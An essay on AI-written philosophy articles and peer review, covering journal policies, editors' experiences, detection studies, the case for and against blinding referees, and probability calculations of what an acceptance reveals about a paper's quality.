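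An editor who wants to find out what happens when a journal publishes an AI-written article has a reason to accept one regardless of its argument. There's no sign that Brennan lowered his standards, but an experiment meant to measure quality would have had to rule that out. It would also have needed more than one AI-written article, and some human-written ones for comparison.

### Why the journal banned AI-written articles

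The journal's new policy is about credentials. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes it from a post by Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University and an associate editor of the journal. According to the policy, journals spread new knowledge and also identify and credential talented researchers, roughly people who can do the work themselves or with other researchers. There are many other ways to share knowledge but few other ways to credential people.

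The journal's reason for the ban would apply to a brilliant AI-written article but not to a weak one that somebody had written alone. Chess organisers likewise forbid players to consult a computer during a game, although computers play better than any human, because a tournament is supposed to show which people are good at chess. If anything, the journal's reason gets stronger as AI-written articles get better, because referees will reject the bad ones anyway, and a rejected article gives nobody a false credential.

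So the ban is no evidence that Goldstein's article was poor. Whether the ban is a good policy depends partly on whether there really are many other ways to share new knowledge. Anyone can post a paper online, but that doesn't mean people will read it. The repositories where philosophers post their drafts are filling up with AI-generated text, according to a study of AI use in philosophy by Maximilian Noichl of Utrecht University. A good AI-written argument would have little to distinguish it from the other papers there.

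A journal could also publish worthwhile arguments without credentialing their authors. The *Journal of Controversial Ideas* lets authors use pseudonyms if they fear for their careers or safety. A pseudonymous article credentials nobody, at least until its author comes forward, and the journal publishes it because the argument seems worth having. In *Strokovna revija*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, one of the journal's co-editors reports that it now receives papers written mostly or entirely by language models. The co-editor asks why the journal should reject such a paper if the best human and AI referees agree that it meets the journal's standards.

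*Philosophy & Public Affairs* would presumably answer that readers and hiring committees treat a signed article as its author's own work. That's a fair point about signed articles, but it doesn't explain why a journal couldn't publish AI-written articles in a separate section, where nobody could claim them on a CV.

### What *Ethics* asks of authors

*Ethics* had already published a policy in December 2025, and its reasons are also mostly about people. As Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* sets out, the journal will not consider work that an AI has authored or co-authored, because an author must take moral and legal responsibility for a paper and an AI tool can't. Authors who present a model's sentences or objections as their own commit plagiarism. They must disclose any AI-generated content, and they may also have to track down the human source of an idea that a model has passed on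 without attribution. (The policy also tells referees to base their reports on their own reading and forbids them to generate any part of a report with AI.)

Douglas Portmore, the editor-in-chief, clarified the policy in the post's comments. He wrote that an author who asks ChatGPT to tidy an awkward sentence, and doesn't acknowledge it, isn't claiming credit for anyone else's work. Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines* quotes an earlier, stricter proposal in which he wanted authors to acknowledge even this sort of help.

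It is unclear whether *Ethics* would have considered Goldstein's article, because the journal's policy can be read either way. Claude wrote most of the text, which suggests that Claude was an author. But the journal's reason for excluding AI authors was responsibility, and Goldstein approved the drafts, disclosed Claude's role and can answer for every claim. Even if the article were eligible, it would start at a disadvantage, because the editors say that content which doesn't originate with the author may be less publishable, other things being equal.

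A rejection under this rule would be little evidence of how good the argument was. Two papers could give equally good reasons, and the editors could prefer the one whose author had thought of them unaided. They are entitled to that preference, but it means that the number of AI-written papers *Ethics* turns down won't be a measure of their quality.

In *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, the psychologist Paul Bloom discusses a comment by the philosopher N. Ángel Pinillos, who objected to the preference itself. Pinillos argued that a medical journal would make a grave mistake if it rejected a paper containing the cure for a deadly disease because an AI had produced it, and he asked what is different about philosophy.

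In a discussion at Daily Nous, Daniel Groll argued that a patient can benefit from a cure without understanding it, but a philosophy paper is useless to people who can't appreciate it. He said people learn to appreciate philosophy largely by doing it. That is a good reason for people to keep writing philosophy, but a weaker reason to refuse to read an argument they can already follow.

Dan Kaufman, another philosopher, goes further in Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*. He argues that philosophers have disagreed about every major question for millennia, so the value of their papers can't come from accumulating truths. He thinks philosophy is closer to literature, and that it matters where an idea comes from and how it's expressed. He adds that obligation and virtue presuppose human feelings, which language models lack.

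A reader replied that philosophers at least learn which versions of a theory fail, and why. That seems right, and it's enough here. Kavka's case of the child conceived to be a slave would count against the principle about harm even if Kavka had felt nothing while writing it, because its readers would still feel the horror. Kaufman may well be right about more personal philosophy, where much of the interest is in how a particular person sees things.

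Editors have not agreed on a common approach. In *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, Weinberg (2026) announced a conference at New York University in April 2027, where the editors of *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, *Ethics*, *Mind*, *Ergo* and several other journals are due to discuss a common approach. Kenny Easwaran commented that he doubted whether such a large and varied profession could or should coordinate.

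### What editors and referees report

It's better to ask the people who have been reading AI-written philosophy whether it's any good. Several described their experiences in the comments under Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*

Easwaran, who edits as well as referees, suspected about a dozen submissions of being substantially AI-written. Only one seemed promising enough to send to a referee. He identified another only after a referee had commented on it, and he apologised to the referee. In his rejections, he pointed out formal machinery the papers set up but never used, and arguments they promised but never gave. About half of the papers seemed to argue that AI systems can't be knowers or give testimony.

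Daniel Greco had seen papers that appeared to be AI-written both as an editor and as a referee, and had never come across one that was otherwise good. They went on for pages while saying very little, or had other serious problems, so he could recommend rejection without mentioning AI. Graham Harman estimated that at least half of the sentences in an article he had recently refereed were essentially lists of terms separated by commas.

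This testimony is informal, but prejudice against AI writing probably doesn't explain it. Easwaran calls himself "ideologically committed" to the idea that a substantially AI-written paper could be worthwhile, and Greco is uncomfortable with rejecting a good paper because an AI wrote it. Either would have had good reason to say so if he had received an excellent one.

One in twelve also looks low compared with ordinary submissions. If Easwaran's journal sent about a third of its submissions to referees, as Ergo does, a dozen typical papers would include about four worth sending out, and the chance of finding one or none would be only about 5 per cent. The comparison is rough, because "a dozen or so" is a recollection and other journals may desk-reject more papers than Ergo does. Still, it suggests that the papers he suspected were worse than average.

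Easwaran wrote comments on the papers because they often contained an interesting idea that he wanted somebody to develop properly. This makes competent pastiche harder to define than it first seemed, because a paper can contain the beginnings of an insight even when its argument is empty. A referee may be right to reject such a paper even though a good philosopher could have developed its idea.

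### The papers that nobody suspected

Easwaran and Greco could report only on papers they had suspected were AI-written, and they often suspected a paper because it was bad. Greco says the papers that strike him as AI-written ramble or have serious problems. Harman likewise expects AI writing to be recognizable by faults that would get a human-written paper rejected.

Suppose an editor receives 16 AI-written papers, of which 12 are empty and 4 are promising. She recognizes 11 of the empty ones as AI-written, because they ramble, but only one of the promising ones. She will truthfully report that she has seen a dozen AI-written papers and that one was promising, which is what Easwaran reports. But a quarter of the AI-written papers she received were promising, and she mistook three of those four for the work of human philosophers.

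Nobody knows whether anything like this has happened. Papers that escape suspicion aren't necessarily good, since a dull paper with no obvious faults may escape it too. Some of the dozen papers that Easwaran suspected may have been written by humans who write badly. The associate professor whose letter prompted the Daily Nous discussion was "completely convinced" after about 20 minutes that a submission was mostly AI-written, but the editor was not.

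Easwaran also doubts that anything truly AI-authored gets past an editor's initial screening. He thinks that if a paper looks real throughout and gives some sort of argument, there is almost certainly a person thinking about the project. Goldstein's article fits this description. But this inference makes a successful AI-written paper hard to discover, because its success will look like evidence of a human behind it. Jade Schiff replied that looking real and giving an argument will become a less reliable sign of human involvement as the models improve.

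AI-assisted text does reach print. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Noichl describes running MELD, an open-source detector, on a sample of 11,957 published philosophy papers. He set its threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1 per cent of papers from 2021 and 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT. He estimates that 12 per cent of the philosophy published in 2026 involves some AI assistance.

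That is far more than the false alarms would produce. But the 12 per cent covers anything that a language model seems to have produced or altered, so a paper that a philosopher wrote in Portuguese and translated with a model could count. We can't tell from Noichl's figure how many of these papers are AI-written, meaning that a model produced most of the text, or whether their arguments work. It does show that editors and referees have approved a good deal of text that models helped to produce, and they probably knew about the models' help in only some cases.

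Authors have reasons to keep quiet about using AI. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, argues that journals increasingly require authors to disclose AI help, but that disclosure damages their reputations, especially if the help was substantial. Few authors in any field seem to comply. Times Higher Education describes a study by Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of Peking University, which found that 76 of more than 75,000 research papers published since 2023 explicitly disclosed the use of AI writing tools. Goldstein is unusual in having disclosed it publicly. A philosopher who had the same success without disclosing the AI's role would have a publication in a leading journal and no controversy, and the new ban adds another reason to hide it.

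In a neighbouring field, the editor-in-chief of an online publication about world politics writes in E-International Relations' *Reflections on Generative AI in Academic Writing* that partly AI-generated submissions sometimes contained insights worth publishing. He and his colleagues published some of these submissions when they couldn't prove that the authors had broken the rules. After a few years, though, he was sick of reading AI text, which he found "boring, lifeless, formulaic". Both reactions may have been correct. An editor who has read hundreds of lifeless papers will find it harder to read the next one patiently, even if it contains a worthwhile insight.

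### The article with disputed references

In August 2025, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published an article by Alexis Demas about the Enhanced Games, a sporting event that permits performance-enhancing drugs. Demas argued that the games undermine health and ethical standards and distort what counts as athletic excellence. Gibson (2026) reports in *Trust, Trouble, and Generative Slip-Ups in Academic Philosophy* that the rival journal *Bioethics* published a critique by Ognjen Arandjelović in March 2026. Arandjelović claimed that some of Demas's references were fabricated and that others didn't support the claims they accompanied. He took this as a clear sign of AI involvement.

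That last step is an inference, because people also copy citations carelessly and misremember what a source contains. Gibson's account dates from the same month as the critique and mentions no response from Demas or correction by the journal, so it gives only one side of the dispute.

If Arandjelović is right about the references, the case is worrying whether or not Demas used a language model. Arandjelović complains that the referees, editors and readers all seem to have missed the problem. Checking that a cited work exists takes a few minutes and no philosophical judgment. Referees who overlook an invented source can hardly be trusted to notice that a real source was misunderstood or that a step in an argument doesn't follow.

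Arandjelović also attacked the article's reasoning, which he considered weak, exaggerated and inconsistent about risk and autonomy. Gibson calls this unremarkable, since philosophers criticise one another's arguments all the time. The dispute about references will probably be easier to settle, because the parties can look them up, whereas they could argue for years about whether Demas was inconsistent about autonomy.

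Udo Schuklenk wrote in an accompanying editorial that *Bioethics* would have caught the article before any referee saw it, because its publisher provides an automated check on references. The check sounds useful, but Schuklenk was comparing his own journal favourably with a competitor, and nobody seems to have tested his claim on this article. Such software may also make pastiche slightly harder to detect, because once every submission has real references, a referee can no longer catch an empty paper by spotting a fake reference and will have to find the fault in the argument.

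*JME Practical Bioethics*, the sister journal of the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, is preparing a special issue on "Doing Ethics with AI". Its editor-in-chief, Brian Earp, has invited authors to debate when, if ever, a journal should publish ethics that an AI has substantially generated, and whether a well-prompted model could make a meaningful advance.

### A competition for AI-written philosophy

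A competition may soon provide better evidence on that last point. The philosophers Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley invited people to submit up to three original essays each, on any philosophical topic. The essays had to be primarily AI-generated, though some human guidance was allowed. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027. The top three essays will win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 available for creative methods. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, Easwaran and Greco.

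The competition avoids the main problem with editors' testimony. Every entry is openly AI-written, so a good one will count as a success instead of being mistaken for human work. Easwaran and Greco can see the best work people could get from the models as well as the papers that are easy to recognize as AI-written. Entrants must also report how they produced each essay, which should make it easier to tell whether the ideas came from the model or from the person guiding it.

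The prize won't show whether blinded referees can recognise an insight, because the judges know that AI wrote every essay and have no human essays to compare them with. It will also go to the best entry, however good or bad the entries are. The $3,000 might go to an essay that *Ethics* would desk-reject, or to one that changes how the judges think about its topic, and readers won't be able to tell which from the announcement alone. The judges' reasons would be more informative, as would their separate scores, which would show how far they agreed.

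## Can referees be kept from knowing that a machine wrote it, and should they be?

The judges of that competition will know that AI wrote every essay they read. A journal's referees usually won't be told, but they may work it out from the style, since a language model's habits run through the whole text and are harder to remove than an author's name.

### Telling machine from human

The best-known test with philosophers is now mostly of historical interest. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser further trained GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put the same ten philosophical questions to Dennett and the model, and collected four of the model's answers to each question without picking out the best. Then they asked people to find Dennett's answer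 among the five.

Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked his answer from among the model's 51 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 20 per cent, and the researchers had predicted 80. Readers of philosophy blogs scored 48 per cent, and ordinary participants were near chance. If the experts guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise Dennett's answer, they recognised it a little under 40 per cent of the time. On two of the ten questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

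It's hard to know what this implies for refereeing. The answers were only 40 to 122 words long, and a full paper gives a reader far more to go on. But the experts knew Dennett's voice and knew that exactly one of the five answers was his, whereas a referee has a single anonymous paper and no such guarantee. GPT-3 was also primitive by present standards.

More recently, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, gave people justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by humans and some by language models. Participants guessed the source of each and said whether they agreed with it. Their guesses were consistently better than chance, but their accuracy stayed below 75 per cent. Length, typing errors, words like "I" and talk of costs and benefits all influenced their guesses. Most of these cues are easy to fake, since anyone can ask a model to write in the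 first person and leave in a few mistakes. Blinding will therefore work best when authors try hardest to hide that they used a model.

Philosophers may not have much of an advantage. In the comments on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, the philosopher Matthew Braham reported that his colleagues had scored between 53 and 66 per cent on an informal test of spotting AI-written text. Sam Duncan scored 75 per cent while only half paying attention, but objected that the texts were hotel reviews, which are short and formulaic even when people write them. Braham agreed that AI writing is easier to spot in longer, more complex texts, but he expects that to change as the models improve.

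Readers can recognise a machine's writing even when it is good. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants rated the moral reasoning of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, slightly above that of an expert ethicist, but could still tell which answers came from the AI. So a good AI-written paper might not pass as human, even if most of the ones that editors notice are poor.

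### When a referee guesses wrong

Blinded referees will often suspect that they know whether a human or an AI wrote a paper, and they will often be wrong. If one submission in ten were AI-written and referees guessed correctly 75 per cent of the time for both human and AI papers, humans would have written three quarters of the papers that referees suspected were AI-written.

Participants in the experiment by Garcia and colleagues were less likely to agree with a judgement if they believed that AI had produced it, whether or not it had. These beliefs were the participants' own guesses, so the belief may have caused the disagreement, or some people may have disagreed with a justification first and then decided that a machine must have written it. Both possibilities are bad for a human author, because the suspicion either makes the referee harsher or gives a referee who already dislikes the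 argument a reason to stop taking it seriously.

Participants also tended to disagree with cost-benefit reasoning, possibly because they expected AI to favour it. Referees with the same expectation could mistake utilitarian papers for machine-written ones. Utilitarians think that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, so their theory requires them to write about costs, benefits and lives saved.

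Philosophers who write in a second language are at risk for a different reason. One of them wrote in a Daily Nous discussion of refereeing that AI tools correct their grammar and make their sentences more natural, but can also make the prose look AI-generated even when the ideas and argument are their own. Another commenter, Gorm, replied that such prose looks AI-generated because it is. Gorm has a point about the sentences, but a referee who infers that a machine also produced the ideas and argument will be wrong.

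An author may never learn that a referee suspected AI. The discussion's host advised referees who suspect it to pause their review, because the suspicion might distort their verdict, and to send the editor a few passages that seem AI-written. If the editor convinces them that they are mistaken, they can finish the report. He also told them not to put the paper through a detector, because doing so may breach confidentiality and the accuracy of detectors is doubtful. Rob Hughes said he might mention his suspicion in the confidential letter to the editor, but would reject a bad paper for its quality. A commenter called Mark suggested recommending rejection without any comments for the author, so that nobody could feed them back into the model.

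Mark's suggestion makes sense if the referee is right. If the referee is wrong, somebody who spent a year on a paper gets a rejection without a report and can't answer the charge because nobody has told them about it. Hughes's approach is fairer because the author at least gets a report, but the referee was already suspicious when looking for faults.

In both discussions, Eli Alshanetsky argued more broadly that editors can enforce rules against plagiarism because they can trace the source, but have no comparable way to verify that a human wrote something. A rule requiring human authorship therefore depends on authors' promises and editors' sense of what human writing sounds like. He thinks editors will give the benefit of the doubt to established philosophers but not to outsiders, which is the inequality that anonymous review was supposed to reduce.

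### Why keep referees in the dark?

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Neither condition depends on who wrote the argument. On this view, knowing who wrote a paper can only distract referees from judging its argument, and blinding prevents this by withholding that fact.

The view is very plausible in mathematics. Braham mentioned at Daily Nous that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, and that other mathematicians had begun checking it. They could do so by calculation, without trusting the model. Braham asked why philosophy should be different. Patrick Lin answered that philosophers can debate most philosophical claims but can't check them in a way that produces a clear consensus.

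Braham replied that some philosophical results can be checked, such as that two principles are equivalent or that a theory collapses into the one it was meant to replace. That's true, but a typical ethics paper also depends on premises that nobody can check this way. A referee's evidence that an argument is sound might depend on the argument's source, even though its soundness doesn't.

Two commenters in the refereeing discussion at Daily Nous disagreed about whether referees need to know if an author used AI. Eric thought a referee should judge a paper's quality and originality, and that needing to know which tools the author used was like needing to know a student's sex to grade an essay. Matt L said that journals sometimes ask him to referee papers slightly outside his main area, and that whether the author used AI to search the literature can affect how many citations he looks up and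 how far he defers to the author's account of that literature. Eric told him to decline such papers. Matt L answered that he usually warns the editor, who almost always wants him to go ahead because referees are hard to find.

Matt L's argument is stronger than Eric's, at least about citations, because referees can't check everything. If they could, Eric would be right. Language models make particular kinds of mistakes, and a referee with only a few hours can use the time better by knowing which kinds to look for.

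Blinding also doesn't remove the influence of style. Aharoni and colleagues showed people ten pairs of answers, each with one by an undergraduate and one by GPT-4, to questions about whether and why certain acts were wrong. People preferred GPT-4's moral reasoning. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the study, attributes this preference to GPT-4's style, as its title indicates. A referee who has only the text will also respond to its prose as well as its argument, although philosophy referees are harder to impress than the general public and most submissions are better than an undergraduate's answer.

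### Is expert authorship evidence?

In July 2026, Eric Schwitzgebel, who had helped to run the Dennett test, argued in a post that Daily Nous quotes at length that philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions. He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever produced it. But he says readers have limited time and can miss nuances in papers even slightly outside their speciality, so they need "evidence about evidence", meaning signs, apart from the argument itself, that the argument is worth taking seriously.

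One such sign is that an expert wrote the text. Schwitzgebel thinks experts' choice of words reflects sensitivities they may not know they have. An expert who reads and approves a model's draft doesn't bring the same sensitivity to its wording, because it is easy to let an approximate word stand once it is on the page. He thinks a human expert's text deserves more initial trust, though he doesn't object to every use of language models in writing.

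Schwitzgebel's own earlier experiment makes this harder to assess. If an expert's phrasing matters so much, one might have expected experts on Dennett to recognise Dennett more than half the time. Schwitzgebel could reply that the difference emerges only over a whole paper, or that it influences readers without their noticing. The second reply would strengthen his case, because readers who can't see the difference have more need to be told who wrote the text, but it would also make the difference very hard to confirm.

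Dale Miller objected that journals can supply the evidence instead. When he comes across an unpublished paper online, it helps to know that a competent philosopher wrote it. But publication in *Ethics* is such strong evidence of a paper's worth that it hardly matters whether the author is human. A commenter called Grumpy Logician doubted this, since papers vary widely even at top journals, and the author has usually thought about the topic far more deeply than the referees have. Miller agreed that he would rather read a philosopher he respects. But he wasn't sure how much he should prefer a paper by an unknown human to one by an AI in the same journal.

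Miller seems right about readers, but his reply doesn't help referees, who have no acceptance to rely on when they judge a paper. If they think well of it partly because they assume an expert wrote it, their acceptance passes that mistaken assumption on to everyone who trusts the journal, and so doesn't replace the evidence of authorship.

Blind review has always withheld the author's name from referees, but until recently they could safely assume that somebody who knew some philosophy had written the paper and meant what it said.

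### Trust and the effort of reading

That assumption matters more than it might seem if Levy is right about how people read. He argues that we can't judge how good an argument is before deciding how far to trust its author, because every serious text needs interpretation, and how we interpret it depends on how much sense we expect it to make.

Levy's best example is a sentence by the French Marxist Étienne Balibar about dialectic and class struggle. G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who had read a great deal of this kind of Marxism and turned against it, cited the sentence as a wonderful specimen of bullshit, meaning something that nobody could clarify. Harry Frankfurt, who probably knew much less about the subject, clarified it without much trouble. He took Balibar to mean that dialectical explanations are especially good at showing how class struggle has shaped history. Levy thinks Cohen missed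 this meaning because he had such a low opinion of Balibar that he no longer read him charitably.

Levy thinks it is rational to limit charity like this, though Cohen may have gone too far. A reader who finds a contradiction in Kant should suspect that they have misunderstood him, but nobody has time to read every submission that way. So referees look for signs that an author deserves the effort. A carefully laid out argument is one such sign, because the author has taken the trouble to expose it to refutation and presumably expects it to survive. With an AI-written paper, perhaps nobody took that trouble or expects the argument to survive, but a blinded referee will still respond to the careful layout.

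When Claude continued some half-written papers by Meme, a commenter at Daily Nous, Meme found some of its reasoning hard to follow and had no confidence that it made sense or was worth the effort of understanding. Meme realised that they had always taken this for granted with human authors, apart from notorious obscurantists. Jessie Ewesmont had the same experience, and now worries about struggling with a passage only to discover that it was machine-made nonsense.

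How far should knowing the source change a referee's opinion? In a review of Levy's book, the philosopher Habgood-Coote distinguishes two ways of understanding its claim that published papers deserve more charity. Publication and later reception might be evidence that a paper is excellent, or they might help to make it excellent. If we apply the distinction to authorship, AI authorship might only be evidence that a paper is weak, in which case a close reading could overturn a referee's low expectations. Or it might itself make the paper worse, however well the argument held up.

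The second view is hard to accept for insights. The earlier example of the nurse who assigned two beds by lot is a challenge to defenders of lotteries, no matter who thought of it. But the first view alone makes blinding a problem, because an insight may be in a passage that takes a referee an hour to understand.

### One paper under three arrangements

Suppose someone submits an AI-written paper that develops the example of the nurse, in which the doctor gives her only dose of a drug to whichever patient is nearer the door. Halfway through the paper comes this sentence:

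> A chance that neither patient could have claimed is not yet a share of the drug.

This may be nothing but a pleasing rhythm. A referee who works at it, however, might find an argument. Each patient has a claim to the dose, and tossing a coin respects both claims, because the doctor gives each patient a chance on account of that patient's claim. The nurse was only allocating beds, so her draw did not respond to anyone's claim to the drug. If so, the doctor should toss a coin even if both patients watched the nurse draw lots. Fairness would then require more than equal chances that everyone can see. (As before, treat the point as new for the sake of the example.)

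Whether the paper makes this argument depends on the rest of the text. A good version goes on to conclude that patients who watched the draw are still owed a coin toss. But if the paper says two pages later that those patients would have nothing to complain about, the sentence played no part in its reasoning, and the referee came up with the argument herself.

A fully blinded referee assumes that a philosopher wrote the sentence, so she spends an evening on it. If she has the good version, she finds the insight and recommends acceptance, which is the best case for blinding. If she has the empty version, she may read the same argument into it, treat the later contradiction as a slip, and ask for revisions that spell out what she thinks the author meant. Someone pastes her report into a language model, and the next draft contains an insight. The journal may get a good paper, but she has credited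 the author with her own idea.

If the journal discloses that the paper is AI-written, she reads the same sentence with less patience. She correctly rejects the empty version, but she may also reject the good one, much as Cohen dismissed Balibar. A very conscientious referee could respond to the disclosure by checking whether the paper's verdicts about different cases fit together, and would then judge both versions well. But that is more work than most referees put into a paper they expect to be bad. Disclosure also depends on honesty. Matt L favours showing disclosures to referees but expects many authors to lie, in which case the honest ones will face the extra suspicion.

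The third arrangement is to tell referees only that some submissions are AI-written, as the organisers of the workshop in Sakana's trial did. A referee then has to decide how hard to work on a paper without knowing who or what wrote it. Suppose that working through a difficult passage proves useful 60 per cent of the time when a human wrote it and 10 per cent of the time when a model did, and that she is willing to do the work if the chance is at least 30 per cent. If a fifth of submissions are AI-written, the average chance is 50 per cent, and she will make the effort with every paper. If 70 per cent are AI-written, the average is 25 per cent, and she will not make the effort with any paper, including those written by humans.

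In practice she would also go by her hunches, so she would lose patience first with the human authors who seemed most like machines. A general warning therefore risks making referees suspicious of everyone, the same risk Levy saw in hoaxes. But journals can't avoid that risk by saying nothing. Any referee who follows the news already knows that some submissions are AI-written, so full blinding is turning into the third arrangement on its own.

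A general warning still seems the best of the three options for an experiment on whether referees can recognise an insight. Referees know what they have agreed to, and researchers can compare their verdicts on human- and AI-written papers without telling them which is which.

Whether a journal should blind its referees depends on which mistake it would rather avoid. Blinding makes a referee more likely to give the good version the reading it needs, while disclosure makes her less likely to read an insight into the empty one. The choice also affects how to interpret a verdict. If a referee accepts the paper about the nurse knowing that a machine wrote it, the argument has probably overcome her low expectations. If a blinded referee rejects it, she has failed to find an insight even after giving the author the benefit of the doubt.

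## What would acceptance of an AI-written moral argument prove?

Suppose a reader knows only that a philosophy journal has accepted an AI-written moral argument. Estimating the chance that the paper contains an insight is like estimating the chance that a patient who tests positive for a rare disease has it. The patient's chance depends on how often the test detects the disease, how often it gives a false alarm, and how common the disease is among the people tested.

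Nobody has measured the corresponding rates in moral philosophy, so all the rates in the calculations below are illustrative. Suppose referees accept half of the papers that contain an insight and a fifth of the competent pastiches, and that every submission is one or the other. The table shows what happens to 1,000 submissions when the base rate, the share of submissions with an insight, is 20 per cent or 1 per cent.

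| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with an insight | 200 | 10 |
| Of these, accepted | 100 | 5 |
| Pastiches | 800 | 990 |
| Of these, accepted | 160 | 198 |
| Share of accepted papers with an insight | 38% | 2.5% |

The referees are equally good in both columns. They accept insights 2.5 times as often as pastiches, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that a paper is an insight by 2.5. If the odds were 1 to 4 before review, they become 2.5 to 4, a respectable chance of about 38%. At 1 to 99, they rise only to 2.5 to 99, and the paper is still almost certainly pastiche.

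At the lower base rate, referees would have to accept no more than about one pastiche in 200 for an accepted paper to be more likely than not to contain an insight. Medical referees fell well short of that standard in Baxt and colleagues' test, where about 7 per cent recommended accepting the faulty paper. If philosophy referees accepted 7 per cent of pastiches, the bottom right-hand figure would rise only from 2.5 to just under 7 per cent.

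### Where the base rate comes from

Writing a philosophy paper used to take months, and few people will spend months on an argument they think is empty. This kept many bad papers from reaching editors. A journal might have received 100 papers a year, 20 of them with an insight. If it now gets another 1,900 from people who asked a model for something publishable, and none of these contains an insight, the share of papers with an insight drops from 20 per cent to 1. Referees with the same habits would accept the same 10 papers with insights as before, but 396 pastiches instead of 16.

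That is the pessimistic case. Better models could raise the base rate by producing insights more often, and by searching for fatal objections so that authors can abandon the papers that have one. But better models will probably also write better pastiche. If the base rate rose from 1 to 10 per cent and referees still accepted 20 per cent of pastiches, an accepted paper would have a 22 per cent chance of containing an insight. That chance would be only 12 per cent if referees came to accept 40 per cent of pastiches.

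The base rate also depends on which papers we count together. Goldstein gave Claude a thesis and corrected its errors, so his article belongs with papers that an expert has directed and checked. The base rate for those papers may be far higher than for papers anyone can produce with a single prompt. The closest thing to a reported figure comes from Easwaran. Of about a dozen papers he suspected were AI-written, he thought one was worth sending to a referee.

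### Trying again

Authors can send a rejected paper elsewhere. If they try up to five journals, and the journals decide independently, a pastiche is accepted somewhere 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵) and an insight 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). An insight is then only 1.4 times as likely to be accepted as a pastiche, down from 2.5 times with a single submission. If 20 per cent of papers contain an insight, so do about 26 per cent of those eventually published, compared with 38 per cent when each paper is submitted once.

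A paper's history matters more than this average suggests. At the same base rate of 20 per cent, a paper that the first journal accepts has a 38 per cent chance of containing an insight. If two journals reject it and the third accepts it, the chance is back to 20 per cent. If four journals reject it and the fifth accepts it, the chance is 9 per cent, lower than for a paper that no referee has seen. Readers can't adjust for this, because published articles don't list the journals that rejected them.

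Journals should not forbid resubmission on these grounds, because half of the insights never appear if authors get one try, and only 3 per cent are lost if they get five. The calculation also ignores revision, although a good report may lead an author from an empty argument to a real one, and it assumes that journals decide independently, which they don't. If they all reached the same verdict on each paper, resubmission would make no difference, and the ratio would stay at 2.5.

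### Choosing among drafts

An author can do much of this in private by having a language model write many drafts, asking another model to referee them, and submitting the draft that gets the best report.

Suppose the drafts are versions of one argument that differ in wording, examples and order, and that real referees would accept a fifth of them if the argument is empty and half if it contains an insight. A simulated referee that predicted real referees perfectly would find an acceptable version among ten drafts 89 per cent of the time for an empty argument and 99.9 per cent for an insight. Acceptance would then be only 1.1 times as likely for an insight as for an empty argument, down from 2.5 times with a single draft, so it would be almost no evidence that the argument contains an insight.

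No simulation is that good, but suppose one approves 70 per cent of the drafts that real referees would accept and 30 per cent of those they would reject. If authors keep generating drafts until it approves one, referees will accept 70 per cent of the insights they receive and 37 per cent of the pastiches, a ratio of 1.9. Even a mediocre simulation therefore removes a good part of the evidence that acceptance provides.

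If the drafts contain different arguments, however, insights will be more common among those the simulated referee approves than among the rest, for the same reason that they are more common among accepted papers. Selecting drafts this way raises the base rate of insights among submissions, roughly as careful philosophers do when they drop their weaker ideas. But if the simulated and real referees look for the same things, the journal's acceptance adds little evidence, because the paper has already passed much the same test.

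### How closely scores can follow quality

The acceptance rates in these examples are guesses, but the figures on how often referees agree put a limit on how good real referees could be. The earlier square-root rule comes from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires:

1. Treat a referee's score, *X*, as the sum of a part that all referees share, *T*, and an error peculiar to that referee.
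2. If the errors are unrelated to *T* and to one another, two referees' scores can correlate only through *T*. Their correlation, the reliability, equals the variance of *T* divided by the variance of *X*.
3. The correlation between *X* and *T* is the standard deviation of *T* divided by that of *X*, which is the square root of the reliability.
4. At best, *T* matches the paper's true quality perfectly, so the same square root is the limit for quality.

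For journals, the meta-analysis by Bornmann and colleagues gives a reliability of 0.34, so the correlation between a referee's score and a paper's quality can be at most 0.58, the square root of 0.34. If scores and quality both follow a bell curve, a referee at this limit would pick the better of two papers about 70 per cent of the time. Averaging three referees' scores raises the reliability to 0.61 and the limit to 0.78. At that limit, the paper with the higher average would be the better one 78 per cent of the time.

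Even these limits may be too high. Bornmann and colleagues found that larger studies reported lower reliability, and when they gave those studies more weight, their estimate fell to 0.23, which would put the limit for one referee at 0.48. Their studies covered economics and law, natural sciences, medicine, and social sciences, with no category for the humanities. The nearest figure for philosophy is for grant proposals rather than papers. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites a reliability of 0.21 for single referees in the humanities and social sciences, which gives a limit of 0.46.

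The formula assumes that referees are interchangeable. If one referee were infallible and the other scored papers by tossing a coin, their scores would not correlate, even though the infallible referee's scores would match quality exactly. An editor who knows which specialist to trust can therefore do better than the limit for a typical referee. To that extent, the earlier defence of disagreement is right.

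### When referees make the same mistake

Averaging referees' judgments works because independent errors tend to cancel out, but it doesn't remove errors that referees share. Shared errors also make referees look more reliable than they are.

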